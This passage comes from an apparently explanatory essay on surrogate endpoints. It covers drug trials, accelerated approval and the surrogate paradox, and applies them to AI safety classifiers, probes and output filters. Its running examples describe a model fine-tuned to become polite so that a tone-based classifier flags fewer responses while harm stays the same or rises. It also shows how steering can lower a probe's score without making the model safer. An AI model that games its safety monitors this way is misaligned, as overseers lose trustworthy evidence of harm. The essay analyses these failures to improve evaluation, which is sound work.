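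Viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood, proved a better surrogate. The virus causes the disease and antiretroviral drugs stop it from multiplying, so viral load is closely tied to both the cause of illness and the way the drugs work. HDL had a plausible mechanism too, so viral load also needed evidence from trials. In the late 1990s, researchers pooled trials that had recorded viral load as well as illness and death, and found that larger and more lasting falls in viral load were associated with slower progression to AIDS. The finding held for drugs that attack the virus at different points in its life cycle. It does not cover every possible treatment, such as one that strengthens the immune system without reducing the virus.

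Bone density regained credibility as a surrogate in a similar way after the fluoride trial. From 2013, a group of academics called SABRE gathered patient records from some 50 randomized osteoporosis trials with more than 150,000 participants. In *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density*, Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025) analysed 22 of the placebo-controlled trials and found that treatments that increased hip density more also tended to prevent more fractures. The relation was similar whether they included all drugs or only those that slow the breakdown of bone, which is encouraging, but only two of the trials with 24-month density measurements tested other drugs. Romosozumab, which both slows bone breakdown and stimulates new bone, raised hip density by about 6% in a year, and its effect on fractures was within the range predicted from the other trials.

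The contrast with fluoride suggests that density works for these drugs because they act on the cells that break down and rebuild bone, and the resulting bone has a normal mineral structure. The Institute for Progress says fluoride's mechanism is exceptional and argues that a similar compound would now fail animal tests of bone strength before reaching patients. That is a reasonable defence of bone density for familiar drugs, but it means the surrogate depends on a separate test to exclude the drugs for which it fails.

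### What a grade means

Regulators grade surrogates by the strength of the evidence behind them. The glossary of the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group uses three grades:

- A candidate surrogate is one whose ability to predict benefit researchers are still evaluating.
- A surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit has strong support from biology or from studies of patients, but too little trial evidence to count as validated.
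- A validated surrogate has a clear biological rationale and strong evidence from trials that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit to patients.

The FDA normally accepts a validated surrogate for traditional approval, which carries no general requirement to prove the benefit later. A surrogate graded "reasonably likely" can support only accelerated approval, and a candidate surrogate supports neither.

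A grade applies to a context of use, a statement of the purpose and conditions for which the evidence is good enough. On 19 December 2025 the FDA (2025) qualified the percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months, measured with a particular kind of X-ray scan, as a validated surrogate for fractures. Phase 3 trials, the large trials that precede approval, may use it in place of fractures when they test investigational treatments for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. This context of use doesn't cover men, spine density or change measured at six months.

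Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, adds two limits. The evidence is for an association at the level of whole trials, so it does not show that an individual woman whose hip density rises will avoid a fracture. A drug with a new mechanism may also need further evidence if it affects fractures in ways that hip density does not reflect.

*Proxy Praxis* reports that progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows or the patient dies, predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. A single grade for progression-free survival across all cancers would therefore be wrong for one of these two diseases.

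Whether a surrogate is valid also depends on the size of the effect. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that muscles need. Researchers chose dystrophin as a surrogate partly because people with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease, typically have a shortened form of it at 10 to 50% of the normal level. Key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of normal to be reasonably likely to help. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen based on levels below 1%, as Kaltenboeck and colleagues recount. Evidence from people with at least ten times as much dystrophin does little to show whether so small an amount helps.

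Regulators' practice is looser than the definitions suggest. The FDA publishes a table of more than 200 surrogates that it has accepted or would accept, but the table doesn't rate the evidence for each one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* recommends that the agency add this information. A 2024 review cited in *Proxy Praxis* looked at 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis connecting effects on the surrogate with effects on patients. Only three of the other 15 showed consistently strong associations. FDA acceptance alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tested a surrogate in this way.

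### Accelerated approval and its record

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, for serious diseases with few good treatments. A company may sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit, but must run a trial to confirm that benefit. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

The FDA approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it lengthened progression-free survival. Confirmatory trials then failed to show that patients lived longer, partly because the treatment killed some of them. The FDA proposed withdrawing the approval in late 2010, the manufacturer appealed, and the FDA withdrew it in late 2011.

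From 1992 to 2021 the FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals. Half became full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. Many of the others had unfinished confirmatory trials, so they can't all be counted as failures. Full approval also doesn't always mean that the surrogate predicted correctly. Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received full approval for patients who can walk although its confirmatory trial missed its main goal. Patients on Elevidys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, compared with 1.9 points for patients on placebo.

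Delays in confirmatory trials were the most persistent problem. In 2022 federal inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had trials past their original completion dates. Once patients can get a drug from their doctor, fewer volunteer for a trial in which they might receive a placebo. In late 2022 Congress responded by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be underway before approval. It also gave the agency a faster withdrawal procedure and made companies report on their trials every 180 days.

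In draft guidance from January 2025, quoted in RAPS's *Accelerated approval*, the FDA generally counts a trial as underway if it has begun enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date, and has made enough progress to suggest that it will finish on time. The agency's broader 2024 draft on accelerated approval was still not final in May 2026, according to the trade publication Clinical Leader (2026).

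Enforcement has become quicker, at least for cancer drugs. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six cancer approvals withdrawn between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since. The average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years for 1992–2013 to 3.2 years for 2014–2024. Some of that fall may be an artefact, because too little time has passed for recent approvals to be withdrawn late.

Other diseases have a weaker record. Eteplirsen is still on sale although its confirmatory trial is overdue. In November 2025 its maker published confirmatory results for two related drugs. After 96 weeks, patients taking them did not climb stairs significantly better than patients on placebo. The company still plans to seek full approval.

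In 2021 the FDA gave aducanumab accelerated approval for its effect on amyloid, although the drug's trials had already measured patients' mental decline. The agency's advisers had voted against traditional approval because those results were unconvincing, and its own statisticians had found no association in the trials between changes in amyloid and changes in patients' condition. Accelerated approval makes sense when the outcome is not yet known, but a surrogate could add little once the trials had measured the outcome directly.

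### The cost of waiting and the cost of being wrong

Patients can die while regulators wait for outcomes. According to one study, early access to cancer drugs through accelerated approval had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. The pathway also brought early HIV drugs to patients who had few alternatives.

A small calculation shows when acting on a surrogate is worth the risk. Suppose an outcome trial will take T years. Let p be the probability that the surrogate is right about the drug, b the deaths the drug prevents each year if it is, and h the deaths the drug causes each year if it is not. Early approval saves lives on average if

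p × b × T > (1 − p) × h × (T + W)

where W is the extra time it takes to remove a harmful drug from the market.

In CAST, the drugs caused about 4.8 extra deaths per 100 patients in ten months. Mortality on placebo was 3.5 per 100, so a drug that halved it would have saved 1.75. Even with W at zero, early approval would have required p to be above 73%. If a disease killed 50 of every 100 patients in the same period, a drug that halved mortality would save 25, and with the same possible harm, p would only need to be above 16%. Regulators could not have done this calculation before CAST because nobody knew the size of the harm. But it shows why a weak surrogate can be acceptable for a disease like untreated AIDS and reckless for people with few symptoms.

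The delay W can be long. Companies have contested three proposed withdrawals of accelerated approvals. Withdrawal took 11 months for bevacizumab and 30 months for Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, came off the market in seven months under the new procedure.

For osteoporosis, the main harm from waiting for fracture results is that companies develop few new drugs. A trial that counts fractures typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants over three to five years and costs more than $500 million. The Institute for Progress expects trials that measure bone density to need 500 to 1,000 patients and cost less than $100 million. The case for using bone density to judge whether a drug prevents fractures is strong, because the fluoride result has been explained and the evidence from many later drugs is consistent.

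But smaller trials are much worse at finding rare harms. A programme of more than 16,000 women revealed odanacatib's risk of stroke, which a trial of 1,000 would probably have missed. A company that saves money by measuring bone density instead of fractures still needs another way to look for strokes.

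## How a treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome

The drugs in CAST suppressed the extra heartbeats that often precede sudden death, but patients who took them died at a higher rate. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) defines it by three causal effects: a treatment raises the surrogate S, raising S improves the outcome Y, and yet the treatment makes Y worse. Others use the term more loosely, for cases where S is only correlated with good outcomes. The looser sense applies to classifiers.

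Statisticians usually code S and Y so that higher values of both are good, which is the reverse of the convention for a safety classifier. The medical examples below use the statisticians' convention.

### A worked example

Suppose that in 60% of people a treatment raises S from 0 to 1, but S has no effect on their outcome. In the other 40% the treatment lowers S from 1 to 0, and each unit of S adds one unit of Y. The treatment affects Y only through S. The average effects are

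treatment on S: 0.6 × (+1) + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2

S on Y: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (+1) = +0.4

treatment on Y: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4

Multiplying the two positive effects gives a predicted gain of 0.08. This prediction is wrong because S improves in people whose outcome does not depend on it.

To check the example against the Prentice criteria, let Y = 1 mean a good outcome, and suppose the 60% never have one. A trial with 1,000 people in each group would give these results:

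| Good outcomes / people | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | 0 / 600 | 0 / 400 |
| S = 1 | 400 / 400 | 0 / 600 |
| All | 400 / 1,000 | 0 / 1,000 |

The example meets the first three criteria because the treatment affects both S and Y, and S predicts Y. Over the whole trial, 40% of people with S = 1 have a good outcome and nobody with S = 0 does. The example fails the fourth criterion because everyone with S = 1 has a good outcome in the control group, but nobody with S = 1 does on the treatment. Researchers who validated S only on untreated people would have missed this problem, because S predicts Y perfectly in the control group. If the 60% always had good outcomes instead, the difference between the groups would appear among people with S = 0.

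When S is binary and positively correlated with Y, the fourth criterion does rule out harm, because ΔY then equals a positive number times ΔS. It does not rule out the paradox as Chen, Geng and Jia define it. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, give a linear example, here without its constants:

S = A + W + noise

Y = −2A + S − 4W + noise

W is an unmeasured trait, and W and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1. The treatment raises everyone's S by 1, which adds 1 to Y, but it also directly lowers Y by 2, so everyone's Y falls by 1 overall. Among people with the same S, treated people have a W that is half a unit lower on average, because part of their S comes from the treatment. Their lower W raises Y by 2, which exactly offsets the direct harm, so the fourth criterion holds. In the data, Y falls by 1 on average for each unit increase in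 S. Someone using the data would therefore predict the harm, but someone who knew only that raising S improves Y would predict a benefit.

### Where the paradox comes from

A treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome if it also affects the outcome directly. A drug might save 4 patients in 100 by raising S and kill 6 in 100 by damaging the liver. Torcetrapib may have done this kind of harm through its effect on aldosterone.

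A common cause of S and Y can also make a useless or harmful surrogate look good. Suppose half of patients are robust, with S = 1 and 90% survival, and half are frail, with S = 0 and 50% survival. Suppose also that raising S from 0 to 1 lowers any patient's survival by 10 percentage points. A drug that brings everyone to S = 1 then doesn't change the robust patients' survival, but it cuts the frail patients' survival to 40%. Average S rises from 0.5 to 1, and overall survival falls from 70% to 65%.

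A treatment can raise the surrogate S and lower the outcome Y even when the two are almost perfectly correlated. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a treatment that adds 1 to everyone's S and subtracts 1 from everyone's Y, while a trait X, equally likely to be 0 or 1, adds α to both when it is 1. If the noise in each measure has variance 1 and half of people are treated, the correlation between S and Y is (α² − 1)/(α² + 5). This is 0.94 at α = 10 and approaches 1 as α grows, but the treatment's effects on S and Y remain +1 and −1.

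The paradox can also arise because effects differ between people, as in the worked example. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces a less extreme example by Chen, Geng and Jia about drugs for irregular heartbeat. In 70% of patients, the drug raises the chance of a normal rhythm from 2% to 99%, but a normal rhythm raises their chance of survival only from 98% to 99%. The other 30% all die without a normal rhythm, and 2% die even with one. In this group, the drug lowers the chance of a normal rhythm from 98% to 79%. Overall, the drug raises the share of patients with a normal rhythm by 62 percentage points but lowers survival from 97.4% to 92.5%.

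These sources overlap. In the heartbeat example, the trait that separates the two groups affects both rhythm and survival, so it is also a common cause. Yin and colleagues point out that if a treatment affects the outcome only through a binary surrogate, and the surrogate and outcome have no common cause, ΔY is the product of the other two effects, even if the effects vary from person to person.

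The strict definition of the paradox does not apply to a classifier's score, because the score does not cause harm. The looser definition covers the model that was retrained to be polite and drew fewer flags while becoming more harmful. The change in content that the score did not reflect corresponds to a drug's direct effect on the patient.

### Principal, strong and consistent surrogates

Frangakis and Rubin proposed principal surrogates in 2002. They started from the idea, explained in *Informed decision‐making*, that each person in a trial has two potential outcomes, one for each treatment, and investigators observe only one of them. Each person also has two potential values of S, and again investigators observe only one. S is a principal surrogate if, among people whose S would be the same with or without the treatment, the treatment does not change the distribution of Y. Frangakis and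 Rubin called this requirement causal necessity, meaning that the treatment can affect Y only where it affects S.

This rules out a drug that does not change some patients' cholesterol but still raises their risk of death. It also accepts blood pressure as a surrogate in the earlier example of frail and robust patients, where the fourth Prentice criterion failed, because only the robust patients have the same blood pressure with and without the drug, and their risk of stroke does not change.

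The definition places no condition on how the treatment affects the outcome in people whose S changes. In the worked example, the treatment changes S for everyone, so S is a principal surrogate even though the treatment does only harm.

Pearl and Bareinboim objected in 2010 that principal surrogacy has little to do with prediction. According to Yin and colleagues, Pearl and Bareinboim gave one counterexample in which a surrogate reliably predicts the treatment effect but does not meet the definition of principal surrogacy, and another in which a surrogate meets the definition but is useless for predicting the effect. Two simpler cases show how each can happen.

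Suppose a test for an infection has no false alarms but misses 10% of infected patients. If a drug is equally likely to cure patients whether or not the test detects their infection, the fall in positive tests is always 90% of the fall in infections, so the test is an excellent guide to the effect of any such drug. But the drug also cures some infected patients who had already tested negative. Their outcome Y (infection) changes while their surrogate S (the test result) does not, so the test is not a principal surrogate.

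The polite model that still gives 200 harmful responses is an example of the opposite failure. If the same 200 prompts get harmful answers from both versions, Y doesn't change for any prompt, so the flag is trivially a principal surrogate. Yet the number of flagged responses falls by a third while the number of harmful ones stays the same.

Investigators cannot tell which patients would have the same S under both treatments, because no patient receives both. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore choose the transformation of a surrogate that performs best under the least favourable pairing of treated and untreated results. Their measure shrinks towards zero when the data are compatible with S and Y moving in opposite directions for the same people. A language model team has an easier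 task because it can give each prompt to both versions, select the prompts whose score did not change, and compare trusted labels on those.

Lauritzen (2004) defines a strong surrogate as one that carries the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome, which rules out any direct effect, harmful or helpful. Every strong surrogate is also a principal surrogate. But the definition allows common causes and differences between people. In both the worked example and the heartbeat example, S is a strong surrogate and the treatment still does harm.

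Strong surrogacy also excludes some useful measures. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) mentions a blood test for a liver enzyme that could spare children with fatty liver disease a biopsy. The enzyme level is useful because it reflects the state of the liver, even though a drug need not act through it. A classifier score likewise reflects a model's behavior without being a step in what causes it, so it cannot be a strong surrogate.

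Chen, Geng and Jia responded to the paradox by defining consistent and strictly consistent surrogates, for which the direction of the treatment's effect on S gives the direction of its effect on Y. By definition, the paradox can't occur with these surrogates, so the practical problem is finding conditions that guarantee consistency.

Even a consistent surrogate can mislead when choosing between treatments or patients. Xu and colleagues give an example in which a treatment improves both the surrogate S and the outcome Y for everyone, but the people who gain most on S gain least on Y. Suppose it raises S by 5 and Y by 1 in half of people, and raises both by 3 in the other half. If there is only enough treatment for half of them, choosing the people with the largest gains in S raises Y by an average of 1 among those treated. Choosing at random raises it by 2, and choosing by gains in Y raises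 it by 3.

### Conditions that exclude the paradox

Write E₁(s) and E₀(s) for the average outcome among treated and untreated people with S = s, and p₁(s) and p₀(s) for the shares of each group with that value. In a randomized trial,

ΔY = Σ [E₁(s) − E₀(s)] × p₁(s) + Σ E₀(s) × [p₁(s) − p₀(s)]

The first sum is the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people with the same S. The second is the change in outcomes that the shift in S would cause if S and Y were still related as they are in untreated people. In the worked example, the sums are −0.6 and +0.2, so the total effect is −0.4. If neither sum can be negative, the treatment cannot worsen the average outcome.

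VanderWeele's conditions from 2013, as Ma and colleagues restate them, achieve this within groups of people who share the same value w of the common causes of S and Y:

- E(Y | a, s, w), the average outcome for people with these values, does not decrease when s rises or when a goes from 0 to 1.
- P(S > s | a, w) does not decrease when a goes from 0 to 1, for any s.

The first line contains two separate requirements, so there are three things to check.

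| Requirement within each group of similar people | Testable without outcomes on the new treatment? |
|---|---|
| On the same treatment, people with a higher S do at least as well | Yes for the old treatment, no for the new one |
| At the same S, treated people do at least as well as untreated people | No |
| The treatment does not reduce the share of people above any level of S | Yes |

The formula uses only the untreated relation between S and Y, so for this argument it is enough to check the requirement about higher S on the old treatment. *Group Sequential Testing of a Treatment Effect Using a Surrogate Marker* (2024) lists similar requirements as standard in surrogate research.

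A rise in average S is not enough to meet the requirement on levels of S. Suppose every patient has S = 1, just enough to survive, and a treatment raises S to 10 in half of them and lowers it to 0 in the other half. Average S rises from 1 to 5, but half of the patients die.

The table's "yes" entries also depend on someone having measured the common causes, which are often unknown. Wu, He and Geng published a version in 2011 that uses only observed averages, without w. In the worked example, investigators who didn't know the groups would see that S goes with good outcomes in the control group and that the treatment raises S from 40% to 60%. Both testable requirements hold, but the untestable one fails. Investigators who knew the groups would see S fall from 1 to 0 in the smaller one, which would warn them without their having to measure any outcomes on the treatment. A team testing a model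 can look for the same warning by comparing scores separately for each type of prompt.

Yin and colleagues derived a test that needs no outcomes on the new treatment and no information about common causes. It applies to a binary strong surrogate and uses S and Y from untreated people, S from treated people, and an outside estimate of γ, the average effect of S on Y. The treatment cannot do harm on average if γ exceeds the smaller of these two quantities:

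2 × P(Y = 1, S = 1 | A = 0) + P(Y = 0, S = 0 | A = 0)

P(S = 0 | A = 1) + P(Y = 1, S = 1 | A = 0)

γ is below the threshold in both examples: 0.4 against 0.8 in the worked example, and 0.30 against 0.37 in the heartbeat example. Yin and colleagues call the condition "almost necessary" because whenever it fails, some harmful treatment would have produced the same data. In one of their examples, the same data fit a treatment that improves outcomes by 14 percentage points and one that worsens them by 10. They also prove that knowing only that γ is positive is not enough to rule out harm, whatever the data.

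Real surrogates rarely come near the threshold. Yin and colleagues applied the test to a trial of intensive blood pressure treatment in 4,733 people with diabetes, and took outcomes on standard treatment from an older British study. The surrogate S was normal blood pressure after a year, and the outcome Y was survival to ten years. They roughly estimated γ at 0.0135 from the worldwide share of deaths due to high blood pressure, but the test required more than 0.688. The data were consistent with anything from 33 percentage points lower survival to 17 points higher. Without the assumption that treatment affects survival only through blood pressure, γ would have to exceed 0.927.

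That result shows how little one can conclude from a change in S, even with a good understanding of how S affects Y, when nobody has measured outcomes on a comparable treatment. It does not show that blood pressure is a bad surrogate, because the bounds allow for the worst common cause that the data permit and leave out the trial evidence that supports using blood pressure.

If an earlier trial measured both S and Y in both groups, investigators can use its data to test all three requirements in the version without w. Hsiao and colleagues published statistical tests for this in 2026. The requirements are sufficient to rule out the paradox but not necessary, so a failed test does not show that the paradox is present. A passed test is evidence against the paradox in the next trial only if the relation between S and Y is the same in both trials, which Hsiao and colleagues consider unlikely.

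Their resilience measures do not require that assumption. The method starts with the curves relating Y to S in the earlier trial, generates many altered curves within a chosen distance of them, and applies each to the S values from the new trial. This gives a range of possible effects on Y. The conclusion is resilient if only curves very different from the original ones produce a harmful effect. The method cannot determine how much the curves in the new trial differ from those in the earlier one, so someone who knows the treatment has to judge the difference.

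A simple version of this calculation works for the team's classifier. If flagged and unflagged responses were still harmful at the old version's rates, the fall from 210 to 140 flags would mean about 62 fewer harmful responses per 1,000. But if flagged responses are still harmful 90% of the time and the harmful share of unflagged responses has risen from 1.3% to about 8.5%, there is no reduction at all. A rise that large would be surprising if the team had only filtered insults out of the training data, but easy to believe if the fine-tuning taught the model to be polite, because this classifier relies on tone.

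### Harm to individuals

A treatment can help on average and still harm many people. Ma and colleagues define an individual surrogate paradox. In its simplest form, the treatment lowers nobody's S and a higher S harms nobody, yet the treatment harms someone. Their example is warfarin, which substantially reduces strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but causes fatal bleeding in a few.

None of the conditions on averages rules out harm to individuals. In an example from Ma and colleagues, 50% of people with S = 0 and 75% of people with S = 1 have a good outcome in both treatment groups, so the fourth Prentice criterion holds exactly. The treatment helps 26.5% of people and harms 23.5%, so the average outcome improves by 3 percentage points.

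A binary strong surrogate rules out the individual paradox. If the treatment acts only through S, it can harm only people whose S it changes. It raises S in those people, and raising S harms nobody. The full definition allows a small share of people to be harmed at each step, and under that definition even a strong surrogate can fail when S has three or more values.

In medicine, investigators can usually only bound the share of people a treatment harms, because they never see the same patient's outcome under both treatments. A team comparing two versions of a model can estimate the share of prompts on which the new version does worse by labelling both versions' responses to the same prompts, with several responses per prompt to separate a real change from chance. Out of 1,000 prompts, the new version might switch from harmful to safe answers on 265 and from safe to harmful on 235. The average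 would improve by 3 percentage points, the same as if the new version had fixed 30 prompts and broken none.

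## A classifier score as a measurement with errors

A text classifier's score is a measurement of the outcome, not a step on the way to it like blood pressure, so it makes little sense to ask how an intervention acts through the score. The medical statistics of measurement error is a better guide, since it covers trials where the instrument that records the outcome makes mistakes.

### Two readings of one response

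The causal diagram for a text classifier has two branches:

intervention (A) → response → classifier score (S)

intervention (A) → response → trusted label (Y)

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats the true label as a fixed function of the prompt and response, and an AI judge's verdict as a function of the same text with some randomness. The model version affects the score only through the response, so which version wrote a given text makes no difference to its score.

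A classifier's error rates can differ between two versions of a model even though the classifier scores any given text the same way. The true-positive rate, for example, is an average over all the harmful responses a version writes, and the two versions may write different kinds. Suppose a classifier flags every insulting harmful response but only a third of the polite ones. The old version writes 85 insulting and 15 polite harmful responses, and the classifier flags 85 + 5 = 90 of them. After fine-tuning, the model writes 10 insulting and 90 polite ones, and the classifier flags 10 + 30 = 40, so the true-positive rate falls from 0.9 to 0.4.

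Landesberg and Narayan distinguish this from the more familiar problem of changed prompts. Even when the prompts are identical, the relation between score and label changes if the new version writes in a style that the judge is biased for or against.

In *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, Bulbulia (2024) draws the same structure as an arrow from the treatment to the error in the measured outcome. His example is a study of whether belief in powerful gods makes societies more complex. If believers keep grander records, their societies will look more complex than equally complex societies without such beliefs. Random assignment does not remove this kind of error. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* describes an unconfounded experiment in which the apparent effect is false, because presenting a source as scientific changes how much credibility people say it has but not how much they privately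 give it.

### Probes and filters

A probe takes its reading before the response exists:

intervention → activations → response → trusted label

intervention → activations → probe score

A team can check whether fine-tuning has altered the probe's input by running the same texts through both versions of the model. If the probe's scores differ, the text cannot explain the difference.

Steering can change a probe's score by construction. To steer a model, researchers add a fixed vector to its activations while it writes. A linear probe computes S = w · h + b, where h is the list of activations, w the probe's weights and b a constant. If a team subtracts α times w from the activations at the point where the probe reads them, the score on any given text becomes

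w · (h − αw) + b = S − α(w · w)

For positive α the score always falls, whether the model's responses become safer, stay the same or turn into nonsense. The team therefore needs evidence from a measure that steering does not automatically change, such as a classifier applied to the finished text. Steering may still work, because activations help produce the response. In that respect, the activations a probe measures are more like blood pressure than a text classifier's score is.

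With a filter, the score does affect the outcome, because it determines which responses users see. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful responses per 1,000 and the filter blocks every response it flags. It catches 90 of the harmful responses and wrongly blocks 45 of the 900 harmless ones, so it blocks 135 in total and lets 10 harmful ones through. If fine-tuning then makes the model polite, as in the example above, the filter catches only 40 harmful responses, so it blocks 85 and lets 60 harmful ones through. The model is no more harmful than before, but users see six times as many harmful responses, even though the number of blocks has fallen by more than a third.

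A stricter filter blocks more responses and lets less harm through, so a count of blocks is hard to interpret unless the team knows whether the model or the filter changed. Using the same classifier to score the responses that got through doesn't help, because it would flag none of them.

### How errors enter the flagged share

Let p be the share of responses that are harmful. Flags come from harmful responses that the classifier catches and from harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

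flagged share = FPR × (1 − p) + TPR × p

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. With p = 10%, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.05, the classifier flags 4.5% + 9% = 13.5% of responses.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the equivalent formula for correct answers in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that a share measured this way is too high when the quality being measured is rare and too low when it is common. For this classifier, false positives and false negatives cancel out when a third of responses are harmful.

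To compare two versions, write 0 for the old one and 1 for the new one, and imagine that the classifier made errors on the new version's responses at the old rates. The flagged share would then change only because p changed. Replacing the old rates with the actual ones accounts for the rest:

change in flagged share = (TPR₀ − FPR₀) × (p₁ − p₀) + p₁ × (TPR₁ − TPR₀) + (1 − p₁) × (FPR₁ − FPR₀)

The first term is the change in behavior, scaled by the quality of the classifier. The other two come from changes in its errors. Here are three possible new versions, all with a false-positive rate of 0.05:

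| | Harmful share | TPR | Flagged share | Change due to harm (points) | Change due to errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 0.9 | 13.5% | – | – |
| Harm halved | 5% | 0.9 | 9.25% | −4.25 | 0 |
| Harm unchanged | 10% | 0.4 | 8.5% | 0 | −5 |
| Harm up by half | 15% | 0.4 | 10.25% | +4.25 | −7.5 |

A team that chose between these versions by lower flagged share would pick the one that left harm unchanged over the one that halved it. It would also prefer the version with 50% more harm to the old version. When harm rises to 15%, the flagged share still falls if the true-positive rate drops below about 0.62.

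Most harmful behavior is much rarer than 10%, and then the false-positive rate matters most. If 1% of responses are harmful, halving that share lowers the flagged share by 0.43 percentage points. A rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 5.43% would cancel that drop, and a similar fall would produce about the same drop even if the model's behavior hadn't changed.

Epidemiologists see the same pattern with disease tests. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports simulations in which a test's true-positive rate differs between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. With no false positives, a true-positive rate of 97.5% in the vaccinated and 92.5% in the unvaccinated typically made the estimated odds ratio 9% too high. Swapping the rates made it 4% too low. But when the test also had a false-positive rate of 1%, the bias made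 the vaccine look less effective in every scenario, whichever group had the lower true-positive rate.

### What follows if the error rates are stable

If both error rates are the same for the two versions, the last two terms disappear:

change in flagged share = (TPR − FPR) × (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose also that the classifier flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, so that TPR − FPR is positive. The flagged share then changes only if the harmful share changes, so a significance test on the flags is a valid test of whether the harmful share changed. The two shares move in the same direction, apart from sampling error, but the flagged share changes by less. In the example, it changes by 0.85 times as much as the harmful share.

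Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, derive the corresponding result for outcomes measured on a scale. If an instrument multiplies every true value by one constant and adds another, and both constants are the same in both arms of a trial, the added constant cancels out of the difference between arms. The estimated effect is multiplied by the first constant, and the test for no effect stays valid. They simulate a trial of iron supplements in which the true effect on haemoglobin is 6.9 grams per litre, and a blood test that reads 5% high raises the estimate to 7.2.

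For a yes-or-no flag, the added constant is FPR and the multiplier is TPR − FPR, which cannot exceed 1, so the effect can only shrink. This is guaranteed because the label has only two values and the team knows which version wrote each response. Bulbulia warns that in general, even error unrelated to treatment is not guaranteed to shrink an effect.

Classifier errors shrink percentage changes more than they shrink absolute differences, because false positives stay in the count however safe the model becomes. When harm halves in the example, flags fall by only 31%. Even if harm disappeared, flags would fall by at most 63%.

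Real classifiers can be much worse than this one. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% are violations. One has a true-positive rate of 0.76 and a false-positive rate of 0.15, while the more cautious judge has rates of 0.57 and 0.08. If the model's violations halved, the number of flags would fall by about 13% with the first judge and 18% with the cautious one, and either drop could easily be mistaken for a minor improvement.

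Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the judge with the larger TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J. The cautious judge is more accurate (90% against 85%) but has a lower J (0.49 against 0.61). In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by a measure equivalent to J found the best of three judges for ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 67.5% for choosing by accuracy. Choosing by J is good advice for avoiding shrinkage, but J doesn't account for the noise that false positives add. The cautious judge and the other judge would need almost the same number of responses to detect a halving of violations.

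Medical researchers have considered using a text classifier to measure a trial's outcome. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* (Lee, Kross and colleagues, 2023) studied a trial with 2,512 hospital patients. For half of the patients, clinicians received a guide that encouraged them to discuss the patient's goals of care, and the outcome was whether the medical notes recorded such a discussion. With perfect labels, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 percentage points between the groups. With a classifier that had a true-positive rate of 82.5% and a false-positive rate of 10.8%, the difference had to be 7.6 points for the same chance of detection.

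The researchers had people check the passages that the classifier flagged. This took 34 hours, compared with an estimated 2,000 for reading the notes without a classifier, and reduced the detectable difference to 5.7 points. Checking flags removes false positives, but the result still depends on the true-positive rate, which the researchers assumed was the same in both groups. Randomization can't guarantee that, because a guide that suggests wording for conversations may also change the wording of the notes.

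A trial can test whether errors are stable if it has a better measure for some participants. In *Accelerometer measurement error in a randomized physical activity intervention trial*, Rogers, Midthune and colleagues (2025) analysed 290 breast cancer survivors who wore motion sensors. An exercise programme could change the sensor's error as well as people's activity, because fitter people may move more vigorously for the same energy. For 82 of the women, the researchers also measured energy use from urine samples and breathing. They found no evidence that the error differed between the groups (p = 0.86). Correcting for the error raised the programme's estimated effect from 48 to 77 kilocalories a day. As with the fourth Prentice criterion, a nonsignificant difference does not prove that there is no difference, but testing for one is far better than assuming that the error is stable.

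Stable error rates also let a team convert a safety limit into a limit on the share of responses flagged, as Feng and colleagues do with the flagged-share formula. In the running example, a limit of 5% harmful responses becomes a limit of 9.25% flagged. The conversion requires error rates measured on the model under test. If the team used the old version's rates, the new version would pass even though 10% of its responses are still harmful, because the classifier flags only 8.5% of its responses.

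### Why stable errors are not the fourth Prentice criterion

Stable error rates mean that S is independent of A once Y is known. The fourth Prentice criterion is that Y is independent of A once S is known. These conditions almost never both hold when an intervention changes the amount of harm.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged response is harmful are

odds among flagged responses = (TPR / FPR) × odds among all responses

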